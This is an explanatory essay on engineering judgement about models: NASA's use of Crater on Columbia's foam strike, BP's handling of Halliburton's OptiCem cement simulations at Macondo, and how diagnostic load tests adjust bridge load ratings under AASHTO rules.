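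The engineers argued that foam is lighter and softer than ice, so the panels could take a steeper impact from foam. They concluded that an impact at 21 degrees was not a problem. Some were uncomfortable with this conclusion, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, but they did no further analysis of the panels. Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the board, said in a briefing published by SpaceRef that there had been "very little discussion" of the panels.

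The argument compared the materials but not the sizes of the pieces. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but the foam block had over 500 times the volume of the ice cylinders, so it weighed about 22 times as much (about 1.67 pounds, compared with 0.075). The slide listed the foam's density beside the results, so the calculation may already have accounted for its low density. In that case, the foam's softness was the only remaining reason to relax the limit, and nobody had measured how much it would reduce the damage.

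Investigators later fired a 1.68-pound foam block at a mock-up of the wing's leading edge, with a planned speed of 775 feet per second, according to another briefing published by SpaceRef. The impact tests produced damage ranging from cracks to a hole 16 by 17 inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the real foam had breached the lower half of the eighth panel on the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure until the wing failed.

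The board also found that the panels were "remarkably tough" and far exceeded their original specification. The engineers therefore had some reason to trust the material, but they didn't know at what point it would break. The 15-degree threshold turned out to be a better guide than the judgement that replaced it. This may have been partly luck, because the ice tests were also very different from a strike by a large block of foam.

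### From the analyst to the managers

The engineer who ran Crater had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam. These were sound, and of the same kind as the objection to running the pump software on water at 70 °C. The engineer had formal training but had used the program only twice before. More experienced Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen all the earlier Crater analyses. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston that January, and the engineer did not consult them.

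At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's database. They still concluded that their limited analysis had not shown a threat to the flight. Boeing's slides made a safe return conditional on further heating calculations, still unfinished, for the loss of several tiles.

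An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings for the Mission Management Team, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, its angle and where it had hit. But he described Crater as the official evaluation tool and didn't mention that the engineers had used it so far outside its tested range. He also saw no issue if the foam had hit the leading edge. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, summed up by saying that there would be no burn-through and that any damage would only need repair after landing. Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis, and the official minutes omitted the foam strike.

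Within about an hour, the conclusion had lost its conditions. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led the assessment, noticed part of the problem and wrote on 26 January that Ham probably wrongly believed all the work was complete. By then the engineers had finished the remaining case, damage near the landing-gear door, and found no threat there either. They had again assumed that the gouge would stop at the dense bottom layer.

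### The photographs nobody took

A photograph of the wing would have helped regardless of who was right about Crater, because it could have shown where the foam had hit and whether it had left a large hole. Engineers and managers started three separate requests for images from the US military, the first on 17 January, the day after launch. In an email on behalf of the assessment team, Rocha warned that without better pictures the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

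Ham ended the requests on 22 January, after the military had begun preparing. She had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They knew of none, but she hadn't asked the engineers analysing the strike. Those engineers then heard that they would need to show a "mandatory" need, which they could hardly do without the images. The board's findings, collected in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, describe this as a reversed burden of proof, because engineers had to produce evidence that the shuttle was unsafe rather than safe.

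The managers refused the requests for photographs partly because they believed earlier images had been poor. However, nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could now photograph, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out. Ham also thought nothing could be done about any damage, which would have made a photograph useless to the crew. But the board found that NASA might have been able to launch the shuttle Atlantis to rescue them if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage might be catastrophic. Ham ended the requests on the seventh day, so a rescue would have depended on someone acting on the first request.

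Experience also seemed to favour the managers. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert they trusted, expected a gouge no more than an inch deep, as after earlier strikes, but his expertise did not extend to the leading-edge panels. NASA knew of four earlier flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, and all had landed safely. Four safe landings prove little. Even if such an event destroyed a shuttle one time in three, four in a row would end safely about 20% of the time:

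(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20.

On the most recent of those flights, moreover, the foam had hit a booster rocket and not the wing.

On 27 January, a NASA engineering manager asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed that there was no threat to the flight, and they all did. The managers therefore did not simply overrule engineers who believed that Columbia was in danger. Most of the structural engineers still wanted photographs. The remaining disagreement was about whether they had enough evidence to judge the threat, which a yes-or-no question about safety could not reveal. NASA now has a formal dissent process, but people can use it only if they recognise that they disagree.

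### What replaced Crater

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found Crater and NASA's other damage tools inadequate. It recommended physics-based models, validated by tests, that could handle debris from any likely source. It also recommended setting damage thresholds in advance, so that a prediction above them would trigger a response such as an inspection in orbit. Under such a rule, engineers would not have had to prove a mandatory need for photographs.

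Walker's tile model calculates the forces in an impact, whereas Crater is an equation fitted to the depths of small holes. Researchers crushed small cubes of foam and tile in a testing machine to measure how each material responds to pressure. The tile began to crush at about 50 pounds per square inch. Walker used these measurements to simulate the pressure during an impact and compared the results with real impacts. For a one-inch cube of foam hitting at 800 feet per second and 30 degrees, the real hole was 0.25 inches deep and the simulated one about 0.3. Because the model calculates forces, there is more reason to trust it than Crater at a new size, but it still needs tests at that size, as the materials may behave differently.

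*Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing Leading Edge* compared one of the leading-edge foam tests with a simulation in LS-DYNA, a general program for modelling impacts. The results matched well enough that engineers went on to use the program for predictions. In further tests, reported by Spaceflight Now, foam weighing as little as 0.044 pounds, less than a thirtieth of the weight of the piece that hit Columbia, caused damage serious enough to threaten re-entry.

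Boeing also built a new tool for predicting damage to the tiles, based on more than 800 foam impact tests. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2012), it gives an answer in less than a second for pieces weighing between 0.0002 and 0.4 pounds. The foam that struck Columbia weighed about four times the upper limit, so the same strike would still fall outside the stated range of this much better tool.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers the use of a model outside its validated range. NASA wrote it partly in response to the board's findings, issued an interim version in 2006 and approved the current one, 7009B, in March 2024. People who use a model outside its validated range must attach a warning to the results with the type of limit exceeded, how far they exceeded it and the effect on the results. When they report to decision makers, they must also estimate the uncertainty,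 or state clearly that they have no estimate, and describe the qualifications of the people who ran the model. NASA recommends, but does not require, that they include dissenting technical opinions.

Under these rules, Ham's team would have been told that the debris had 400 times the tested volume, that the effect on Crater's accuracy was unknown, and that the analyst was using the program for only the third time. This would have made it harder to present the result simply as the output of the official tool. But the engineers could still have written that Crater was conservative and that the true damage would therefore be less, as they believed and argued in their slides. They would have had to state this assumption, but a manager or reviewer would still have had to ask what tests supported it for debris of that size.

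The standard doesn't forbid using a model outside its range, and NASA programmes can adapt its requirements with approval. Some flexibility is probably sensible in an emergency. More general impact simulations existed in January 2003, but Boeing and NASA hadn't approved them for this work because matching them to test data would have taken too long. The engineers had Crater for a quick calculation, and photographs could have made up for its limits.

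## Macondo, 2010: a drilling team sets aside a cement simulation

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in US history. BP was in charge of the well, and its contractor Halliburton had finished pumping cement to seal the bottom earlier that day. A Halliburton simulation on 18 April had predicted a "SEVERE" gas flow problem, but BP's engineers went ahead with the cement job.

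Unlike the Columbia engineers, who discounted Crater's predictions in a single assessment, BP's team changed its mind about its simulation within days. The team relied on a favourable run on 14 April, ordered equipment because of less favourable ones on 15 April, and reversed that decision on 16 April. Most of the known details come from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by investigators working under Fred Bartlit, Chief Counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

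### Casing, cement and centralizers

Casing is steel pipe that lines a well. The last casing at Macondo was 7 inches wide in its lower part and reached about 18,300 feet below the rig, where most of the hole was 10 to 11 inches wide. A crew seals the gap between pipe and rock, called the annulus, by pumping cement down the casing, out of the bottom and back up the outside. The cement has to push out the drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds back oil and gas while the well is open.

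This works best if the pipe is in the middle of the hole. Centralizers are devices on the casing, often with bowed springs, that hold it away from the rock. Engineers describe the pipe's position by its standoff, which is 100% when the pipe is centred and 0% when it touches the wall. The industry's rule of thumb is 75%. In a hole 10.5 inches wide, a centred 7-inch pipe has a gap of 1.75 inches all round. At 50% standoff, the gap is about 0.9 inches on one side and 2.6 on the other.

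Cement flows more easily up the wide side of the annulus and may leave a strip of mud on the narrow side. This is called channeling, and oil or gas can later flow through the strip. Channeling also makes the cement rise higher, because the same volume fills less of the annulus, and the taller column presses harder on the rock below.

BP was particularly worried about the pressure in the well. On 9 April, the rock had fractured and drilling mud had drained into it, so BP stopped drilling considerably short of the planned depth. Too little pressure would let oil and gas into the well, and too much would fracture the rock again. To keep the pressure down, BP and Halliburton planned to use only about 60 barrels of cement, pump it slowly and lighten most of it with nitrogen bubbles. They recognised that such a small volume left little margin for error.

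### The run that supported the design

Halliburton's simulation program was called OptiCem. The inputs listed in Halliburton's *Macondo #1 9 7/8" X 7" Production Casing Design Report* (2010), which contains the results of the 18 April run, include:

- the width and tilt of the hole
- the dimensions of the casing
- the fluids, their volumes and their pumping rates
- the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the rock
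- the number and positions of the centralizers.

OptiCem used these inputs to predict the pressures during the job and where each fluid would end up. It also predicted channeling and calculated a "gas flow potential", a number that it classed as minor, moderate or severe. Such programs can't model the flow precisely, and their results depend on the accuracy of the inputs.

In mid-April, BP was deciding whether to line the well with a "long string", a continuous casing running up to the wellhead at the seabed, or with a shorter pipe hung from the casing above, which would have cost substantially more. On 14 April, Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked in BP's Houston offices, ran OptiCem for the long string. He didn't yet have measurements of the hole's width, so he assumed an ideal hole. He also assumed a standoff of 70% instead of calculating it from the centralizers BP planned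 to use. The run predicted no significant channeling. According to the Chief Counsel's team, BP relied almost exclusively on this result to conclude that it could cement a long string.

BP had only six centralizers for this casing. Its September 2009 plan required at least 16 and its January 2010 plan at least 11, though both plans were for a deeper well and a wider casing. On 31 March, the BP engineer Brian Morel asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and could have made more in time, but Morel didn't ask it to. The team decided that six would do before anyone had simulated the job with that number.

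### Fifteen more centralizers

On 15 April, BP gave Gagliano measurements of the hole. He ran OptiCem again, this time calculating the standoff, and found that six centralizers would not prevent channeling. He warned BP that afternoon and then simulated more centralizers. Halliburton (2010) gave the results for 10 centralizers in an earlier report with the same title as the one of 18 April. Less than three hours later, Halliburton's *Production Casing Design Report* (2010) gave the results for 21.

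| Run | Centralizers | Predicted top of cement | Peak pressure, as equivalent density | Gas flow potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April, 3:30 pm | 10 | 16,245 feet | 14.75 pounds per gallon | 7.65 (moderate) |
| 15 April, 6:12 pm | 21 | 17,258 feet | 14.63 pounds per gallon | 2.56 (minor) |
| 18 April, 11:25 am | 7 | 16,140 feet | 14.80 pounds per gallon | 10.29 (severe) |

BP wanted the top of the cement at about 17,300 feet. With 21 centralizers, OptiCem predicted a column of cement about 1,040 feet tall outside the casing. With seven, it predicted a column about 2,170 feet tall from almost the same volume of cement. Engineers express the pressure of a moving fluid as the density of a still fluid that would exert the same pressure. Gagliano later testified that BP had told him to keep this density below 14.7 pounds per gallon, a limit that only the run with 21 centralizers met.

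The runs differed in more than the number of centralizers. For the pipe above the top centralizer, Gagliano assumed a standoff of 50% in the run with 10 and 70% in the run with 21. In the 18 April run, OptiCem calculated the standoff. That run also used a pump rate of 2 barrels a minute, whereas the earlier runs used 4 for most of the cement. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra centralizers. The run with 21 may look better partly because the 70% assumption was generous.

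Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, took the results seriously. He got permission from a senior manager to order 15 more centralizers, as many as one helicopter could carry. In an email that night, he wrote that "we needed to be consistent with honoring the model". The team worried mainly that a taller column of cement would fracture the rock, and paid less attention to the danger of gas getting through the cement.

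Morel was on the rig and didn't know about the order. He thought it was too late to get more centralizers and suggested rearranging the six. "It's a vertical hole so hopefully the pipe stays centralized due to gravity," Morel (2010) wrote. The hole tilted by less than one degree near the bottom. But even at a tilt of 0.6 degrees, a pipe hanging straight down from the centre of the hole, with a gap of 1.75 inches around it, would touch the wall within about 14 feet, so gravity alone was unlikely to keep hundreds of feet of pipe centred.

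### The engineers' case for six

The helicopter landed with the centralizers on the morning of 16 April. BP's engineers had expected centralizers with built-in collars to hold them in place on the pipe, but these had separate stop collars, which were coming by boat. Weatherford had sent drawings that showed the separate collars, but the team had apparently not read them carefully. Morel told John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, that the boat would arrive in plenty of time.

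Guide cancelled the plan anyway. He argued that separate collars tended to come off as the crew lowered the casing. The centralizers could then slide out of position or jam against the well, leaving the casing stuck before it reached the bottom. He also objected to the installation time. In a letter to BP's chief executive, Congress (2010) quoted his email: "it will take 10 hours to install them", followed by "I do not like this". Walz accepted the decision and apologised to the team for ordering the wrong type.

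The engineers were right to consider the risk of a jam, because the simulation predicted only what the cement would do once the casing was in place. It is less clear how likely a jam was. Guide had run hundreds of casings and had recently seen a jam on another well. According to Walz, this type of centralizer had been used only twice before, once with problems. But the Weatherford technician whom BP had flown to the rig had installed centralizers on ten jobs, and none had jammed. Ten good jobs don't prove that the risk was small, just as four safe landings didn't prove it for the shuttle. Still, nobody asked the technician, who could have told the team more about this design.

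The team also thought a bad cement job was the lesser problem because a crew could repair it with a "squeeze" job, punching holes in the casing and forcing more cement through them. The BP engineer Brett Cocales wrote that he "would rather have to squeeze than get stuck". This preference was reasonable if those were the only two bad outcomes.

A squeeze job helps only if someone notices that the cement has failed, and a channel in cement more than three miles below the rig is less obvious than a stuck casing. BP planned to check the cement with an acoustic tool only if mud drained into the rock during the job. All the mud came back to the surface, which showed that the rock had not fractured but didn't show whether the cement had channeled. On the morning of 20 April, BP therefore sent home the technicians waiting on the rig to run the tool. Their services would have cost about $128,000 and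 taken about eight hours of rig time.

The Chief Counsel's team acknowledged that most operators would not have run the tool at that stage. It thought BP should have, because the cement job was unusually risky and BP was about to replace much of the heavy mud in the well with seawater, which would leave the cement as the only barrier to oil and gas inside the well. Neither company's engineers appear to have considered that poor centralization might make a blowout more likely. They had weighed the risk of a stuck casing against having to repair the cement, but not against a cement failure that nobody noticed.

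### Flaws in the 18 April run

BP didn't tell Halliburton that it had gone back to six centralizers. Gagliano heard about it from a colleague on the rig and emailed BP to confirm. When nobody replied, he ran OptiCem again on his own initiative. By the time the run was ready, at 11:25 am on 18 April, the crew had been lowering the casing for eight hours. He sent BP the results at about 9 pm. By then, adding centralizers to the bottom of the casing would have meant pulling it back up, but BP could still have changed the plan for checking the cement.

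The run had three defects, and BP pointed them out after the accident.

Gagliano had entered seven centralizers instead of six. This probably made the prediction too favourable, since fewer centralizers hold the pipe less well. (The letter from Congress ties the "SEVERE" warning to six.)

He had also spaced them evenly, 45 feet apart, while Morel had chosen uneven positions to suit the hole. Morel's positions may have been better, though it is unclear how he worked them out. Two-thirds of them were within 15 feet of a position in the simulation, so the two layouts were not very different.

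The pore pressure used in the simulation was also wrong, which could have greatly affected the gas prediction. In the 18 April run, the fluids in the well pressed on the reservoir at 13,405 pounds per square inch, only 208 more than the pore pressure of 13,197. A 1% error in the pore pressure would change that margin by nearly two-thirds. The "SEVERE" rating was therefore open to serious doubt, but the error gives no obvious reason to doubt the prediction of channeling.

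However, Gagliano had used the same pore pressure on 15 April in both the 10-centralizer and 21-centralizer runs, so the error can't explain why the rating got worse. Anyone who rejects the "SEVERE" rating because of it should also reject the "MINOR" one.

The Chief Counsel's team found it unclear whether fixing the inputs to the 18 April simulation would have removed the channeling and gas flow it predicted. The team also called that run the most accurate simulation of the job made before the blowout, and BP's own investigation reached the same conclusion.

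### Relying on the model only when it was favourable

BP's engineers had some reason to doubt OptiCem. Guide questioned its accuracy, and BP's in-house cement expert, Erick Cunningham, said that all such models have limits and need engineering judgement. After the accident, a BP representative described Halliburton's modelling as little more than a marketing tool.

The same doubts also applied to the 14 April run, which had worse inputs. Gagliano had run it without measurements of the hole or positions for the centralizers. BP's engineers knew the data were incomplete but still used the run to justify the long string. The Chief Counsel's team therefore found BP's scepticism about the later result hard to reconcile with its "near-total reliance" on the earlier one.

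The two decisions were also linked. BP had approved the long string in a formal review of design changes that relied on a standoff of 70%. When the team went back to six centralizers, it abandoned the condition under which the simulation had supported the design. Rejecting OptiCem altogether would have been more consistent, but the team would then have needed other evidence that it could cement a long string, and it had no other analytical tool at the time.

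A corrected run was the obvious way to settle the matter. Gagliano had produced two runs in one afternoon, and about a day and a half passed between Guide's decision and when the crew began lowering the casing. BP could have sent Gagliano the real number and positions of the centralizers and an updated pore pressure. Morel seems to have expected something like this. When he and Cocales discussed his centralizer positions, they agreed to argue it out "after we get the actual vs model data". But BP never asked for the corrected run, and Halliburton never did it.

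The team didn't consult Cunningham about the decision either. In the same exchange as Cocales's message about squeezing, a BP engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story" and predicted a good cement job.

A corrected simulation run might have supported the engineers. Morel's centralizer positions might have reduced the predicted channeling, and a different pore pressure might have lowered the gas rating. BP would then have had evidence for its decision and a better idea of the remaining risk. Without that run, the defects gave BP reason to doubt the prediction but no evidence that six centralizers were enough.

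### A warning on page 18

Halliburton's report of 18 April is 33 pages long and has no summary. The gas warning is on page 18, below a table of pump pressures. It consists of the number 10.29 and a statement that the well "is considered to have a SEVERE gas flow problem". The next sentence puts the well in "flow condition 3", without explaining what the condition means or what an engineer should do. The 15 April reports use the same wording with "MODERATE" or "MINOR" in place of "SEVERE", so a reader skimming the new report could easily miss the change. The channeling appears only on page 23, as unexplained jagged lines on a diagram of the well.

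Gagliano did little to draw attention to the warning. He attached the report to an email with the latest procedures for the cement job and didn't mention the risk in the message. He had been more direct on 15 April, when he wrote that the updated model showed channeling and rising pressure. He later told congressional investigators that he had recommended 21 centralizers but "did not think there would be a well control issue". After the blowout, Halliburton argued that BP's engineers should have heeded the predictions in its reports.

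The Chief Counsel's team criticised the format and concluded that BP's engineers had read the predictions only cursorily, if at all. A short summary on the first page would have been easy to write. The format doesn't fully explain the decision, because some of the engineers knew about the warning. Gagliano spoke to Walz about channeling on the morning of 19 April, and Walz then spoke to Guide. Walz told BP's investigators that they had briefly discussed the "SEVERE" rating but believed the foamed cement would protect the well against gas. A clearer warning might have made more difference to people outside that conversation. Transocean, which ran the rig, never learned that Halliburton had recommended more than six centralizers.

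### Would more centralizers have prevented the blowout?

Halliburton and BP agree that the cement failed to seal off the oil and gas but disagree about why. Halliburton blamed the small number of centralizers, citing its 18 April simulation. BP's investigation concluded that the decision to use six "likely did not contribute" to the failure to seal the main oil and gas zones.

BP's case is stronger if the oil and gas came up the inside of the casing, as the Chief Counsel's team thought likely. To get inside, they had to pass through the cement in the shoe track, roughly the lowest 190 feet of the casing. Centralizers affect the cement in the annulus, the space outside the casing, so poor centralization may have had no direct effect on the shoe track cement. But the oil and gas had to get past the annulus cement first. If more centralizers had made that cement sound, the failure in the shoe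 track would not have mattered.

The Chief Counsel's team rejected both companies' claims as unproven. It criticised Halliburton for relying on a run with the wrong inputs, and BP for offering little technical analysis of its own. Halliburton maintained that a corrected run would still predict channeling, but ten months after the blowout it had not published one. The team inferred that the results were unfavourable to Halliburton, though a company facing lawsuits may have other reasons to withhold results. The team concluded only that using six centralizers had increased the risk of failure.

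Other possible causes included mud contaminating the cement and valves in the casing failing to close, which would have let cement flow back. The foamed cement itself was also suspect, because nitrogen bubbles that merge or escape before the cement sets can leave it porous enough for oil and gas to pass through. The target density was 14.5 pounds per gallon, and a sample that sets at a higher density has lost nitrogen or never held enough.

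In three of Halliburton's four tests before the accident, the samples set at densities between 15.1 and 17.6 pounds per gallon. The fourth test gave 15.0, which was arguably acceptable. Chevron later ran nine tests for the commission, using the same recipe and similar materials, and couldn't produce a stable foam in any of them. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that the foam pumped at Macondo was "very likely unstable".

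OptiCem could not have revealed this problem. In the 18 April run, most of the foamed cement in the annulus had a density of 14.3 to 14.4 pounds per gallon, as it would if the nitrogen stayed in place. The simulation therefore did not account for the foam's stability, and correcting the centralizer and pore pressure inputs would not have changed that. Even if 21 well-placed centralizers had put the cement in the right place, the cement itself might still have been bad.

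The team had too little evidence to be confident in rejecting the extra centralizers, but the blowout doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. The team was mistaken, though, to count on the foamed cement to protect against gas. Halliburton had a failed stability test of the foam from about 15 April, before the casing went in, but never sent BP the result.

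## Bridge load ratings: testing a calculation that engineers doubt

Bridge engineers who doubt a calculated load rating routinely check it by putting trucks of known weight on the bridge, measuring how much the girders stretch, and adjusting the rating by a set formula. By contrast, BP never asked for a corrected run of its cement simulation, and NASA's managers never got a photograph of Columbia's wing.

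### How software rates a bridge

A load rating is an estimate of how much traffic an existing bridge can safely carry. Engineers in the United States follow AASHTO's *The Manual for Bridge Evaluation* (2018), published by the association of state highway officials and incorporated in federal bridge regulations. Rating software works through the parts of the bridge and the ways each might fail, such as by bending, and calculates a rating factor for each. The lowest one governs. In simplified form:

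rating factor = (capacity − effect of dead load) / effect of the vehicle

Dead load is the weight of the bridge itself, including the road surface. The vehicle is a standard one, and engineers normally add 33% to its effect because a moving truck bounces. If the factor is at least 1, the bridge is adequate for that vehicle. A factor below 1 amounts to a recommendation to act, because the owner may then have to post the bridge (put up signs limiting vehicle weight), strengthen it or close it.

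Each term also contains a safety margin. Schanck and Davids (2020), in *Field Live-Load Testing and Advanced Analysis of Concrete T-Beam Bridges*, multiplied the capacity by 0.9, the dead load by 1.25 and the vehicle's effect by 1.33. Suppose a girder can resist a bending moment of 1,000 kilonewton-metres, and that dead load uses up 320 of this and the vehicle 470, including the bounce. Then:

(0.9 × 1,000 − 1.25 × 320) / (1.33 × 470) = 500 / 625 = 0.80

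Without the safety margins, the girder has to resist 790 and can resist 1,000, so the same calculation that gives a failing rating of 0.80 also predicts that the girder will hold. A rating below 1 means that the margin is smaller than the rules allow, but the girder's predicted strength may still be well above the load.

### A sound bridge with a low rating

Disagreement typically begins when an engineer inspects an old bridge, finds little wrong with it and learns that its rating is well below 1. Schanck and Davids describe this problem in concrete T-beam bridges, whose girders and deck form a row of T shapes. People often regard these bridges as robust, and many are in good condition, but they were designed for lighter trucks and get very low ratings. If the ratings are right, the state may have to spend millions on strengthening or replacing bridges that seem to work.

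Engineers sometimes dispute a rating of 0.80 by pointing out that the bridge carries its everyday traffic. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because a bridge with that rating should be able to carry that traffic.

Nor does a long record of safe service say much about rare heavy loads. Suppose a bridge is so weak that a load heavy enough to break it arrives once in 200 years on average. The chance that it gets through 50 years without meeting one is

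(199/200)^50 ≈ 0.78.

Few owners would accept a bridge with a 1-in-200 chance of collapsing each year, but surviving 50 years is only weak evidence that a bridge is safer than that. A much stronger bridge would almost certainly survive those 50 years, but that is only about 1.3 times as likely as the weak bridge surviving them.

The Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019) gives an estimate, based on weighing trucks in motion, that the heaviest load in one lane over 75 years will average 1.79 times the standard HS20 design truck. Safety margins are meant to cover such loads. A 50-year-old bridge may not have carried its heaviest load yet, and it will be older and perhaps more corroded when it does. The absence of cracks is also less reassuring about shear failure, where one part of a girder slides past the next, because concrete can fail this way with little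 warning.

Service history is better evidence if someone has weighed the traffic. The Transportation Research Board suggests checking a bridge's calculated capacity against the weights of the vehicles that cross it. One recorded crossing by a truck much heavier than the rating vehicle could be stronger evidence than decades of crossings by unweighed trucks.

### What the calculation leaves out

The engineer may still be right, because simple rating models leave out several sources of strength.

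If a concrete deck sits on steel girders without connectors, the model treats them as separate layers. In practice, friction and bond may make them bend as one deep beam, which is called unintended composite action. The effect can be large. Two identical planks glued together bend only a quarter as much as the same planks stacked loose.

Restraint at the supports also reduces the bending in the middle of the span. Engineers usually model the ends of a girder as free to rotate, but a rusted bearing or a steel dowel may hold them. Parapets, kerbs and pavements can stiffen the edges of the bridge, although designers usually count them only as weight.

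Finally, girders may share a load more evenly than the standard formulas predict. These formulas give each girder a distribution factor, the largest fraction of one lane's load that it should have to carry. If the deck spreads the load more widely, the most heavily loaded girder carries less than its factor predicts.

The AASHTO manual has headings for unintended composite action, unintended restraint and the contribution of secondary members, but rating models usually omit these factors because engineers can't be sure of them without examining the particular bridge. Other omissions, such as an unrecorded layer of asphalt or undetected corrosion, make a rating too high. An engineer who adjusted a rating by hand only for the factors that raise it would repeat the mistake that Boeing's engineers made with the shuttle's tiles.

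### A diagnostic load test

Engineers rate most bridges by calculation alone. According to *Appraisal of State-of-the-art of Bridge Condition Assessment* (Zureick and O'Malley, 2009), they may load-test a bridge when the calculation gives an unsatisfactory result or when they lack the information to do one. The usual method is a diagnostic test, which measures how the bridge responds to ordinary heavy trucks and typically takes about a day.

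Strain is the change in a material's length divided by its original length. One microstrain is one part in a million, so at 200 microstrain a metre of concrete has stretched by 0.2 millimetres. The procedure below combines the Transportation Research Board's advice with what Schanck and Davids did in Maine.

1. Engineers study the plans, inspect the bridge and calculate its rating. They should already have an idea of where any extra strength might come from.
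2. They attach strain gauges. In Maine, each girder had three at midspan, on the underside of the deck, halfway down the girder and at the bottom. Some girders also had gauges near their ends, to detect restraint.
3. They weigh the trucks. The Maine team used loaded three-axle dump trucks and weighed them wheel by wheel on portable police scales.
4. They set the gauges to zero, so that the readings show only the effect of the trucks. Then they back the trucks onto the bridge one at a time, wait for the strain to level off, and repeat the test with the trucks in other positions.
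5. They check the readings on site. The same truck in the same place should produce the same strain, twice the load should produce twice the strain, and the gauges should return to zero when the trucks leave.
6. They calculate the strain that the rating model predicts for those trucks in those positions, and compare it with the measured strain.

Engineers also have to decide whether to believe a field measurement, because gauges can be wrong. At a bridge in Levant, the gauge at the bottom of the central girder read 34.5 microstrain, badly out of line with the others. The researchers sensibly replaced that reading with 81.8, extrapolated from the two gauges above it. If they had accepted the original reading, the girder would have seemed to be carrying less than half as much load.

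### From strain to a new rating

If the bridge strains less than predicted, AASHTO allows engineers to raise its rating:

tested rating = calculated rating × *K*

*K* = 1 + *K*ₐ × *K*_b

*K*ₐ = (calculated strain / measured strain) − 1

*K*ₐ is the benefit found in the test, and *K*_b is the share of it that engineers may claim. Take the girder with a rating of 0.80. Suppose the model predicts 200 microstrain under the test trucks, the gauges record 140, and *K*_b is 0.8:

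*K*ₐ = 200/140 − 1 ≈ 0.43

*K* = 1 + 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 1.34

tested rating = 0.80 × 1.34 ≈ 1.07

The bridge now passes. An engineer who asks for a test can also end up with a lower rating, because *K*ₐ is negative when the measured strain is higher than the calculated strain.

*K*_b depends on how heavy the test load was and on whether engineers can justify assuming the bridge would behave the same way at 1.33 times the rating load.

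| Test load, as a share of the rating load | *K*_b if the behaviour can be extrapolated | *K*_b if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Above 70% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The choice of *K*_b can determine whether a bridge's rating reaches 1.0. For the same strains, the example bridge would have a rating of 1.14 if *K*_b were 1.0, but only 0.97 if it were 0.5. If *K*_b were 0, the rating would stay at 0.80 however well the bridge performed in the test.

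A load rating should not count all the extra strength measured in a test, because some of the strength present under an ordinary truck may be gone under an extreme one. A deck held to its girders only by friction and bond can slip, after which the two bend separately. A stuck bearing can break free, or a maintenance crew can repair it, and either change would increase the bending at midspan. Parapets may stop contributing strength at higher loads. Uncracked concrete carries some tension but loses most of that ability when it cracks. Weather also affects test results, since cold asphalt is stiffer than warm asphalt, and the Transportation Research Board advises against basing ratings directly on tests done in the cold.

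Better load sharing is more likely to last, because it comes from the layout of the deck and girders. But *K*_b reduces the benefit by the same fraction whether the benefit comes from load sharing or from a rusted bearing. The Transportation Research Board describes a method that can give full credit for load sharing and none for the bearing. Engineers adjust a detailed computer model until it reproduces the measured strains, then remove the mechanisms they don't trust and recalculate the rating. This requires more judgement, since different combinations of adjustments might fit the same strains.

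A diagnostic test shows how a truck's load spreads through the structure, which changes the denominator of the rating equation. Engineers still have to calculate how much load a girder can carry before it fails, because neither method measures the bridge's capacity.

### Ten bridges in Maine

In the summer of 2018, Schanck and Davids tested five concrete T-beam bridges built between 1931 and 1952. The test trucks produced between 79.5% and 93.2% of the bending caused by the standard rating load. The researchers were not confident that the concrete would remain uncracked at higher loads, so they used a *K*_b of 0.5. The table gives the ratings for the interior girders, which were the lowest on each bridge. The last column gives what those ratings would have been with a *K*_b of 1.

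| Bridge | Calculated rating | Tested rating | Rating with nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levant | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Hampden | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Unity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Atkinson | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Columbia, Maine | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.41 |

All five ratings rose, by 28% on average, but only two of the four bridges that had started below 1 ended above it. If an engineer had insisted that all four were adequate, the tests would have supported that judgment for two of them.

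The two bridges that still failed did so for different reasons. At Hampden, the test found a large benefit, and the bridge would have passed if *K*_b had been above about 0.61. Whether it passes therefore depends on whether the extra strength found in the test would remain under a heavier load. At Unity, the benefit was small, and even full credit for it would not have been enough. The central girder there carried about 0.60 to 0.66 of a lane's load, close to the 0.635 given by the standard formula, so there was little extra load sharing to find. At Levant, by comparison, the central girder carried 0.49 with four trucks on the bridge, while the formula gave 0.685. The Unity bridge also carried about five inches of asphalt, which added weight but no strength that the researchers could count.

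The results also depend on the assumed strength of the concrete. The rating rules set it at 2,500 pounds per square inch based on the age of the bridges, but old concrete is often much stronger, and stronger concrete is stiffer. A stiffer girder strains less under the same load, so comparing its measured strain with a prediction for soft concrete would make it appear to carry less load than it does. Schanck and Davids therefore calculated the expected strains for concrete of 5,000 pounds per square inch, which made them about 30% lower. If they had used 2,500, the same measurements would have given the Unity bridge a tested rating of about 1.03 instead of 0.84. The calculated strain therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the measured strain when a load test is reviewed.

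The gauges were set up to measure bending, so the tests gave no grounds for raising the shear ratings. An engineer worried about shear would have learned little from them.

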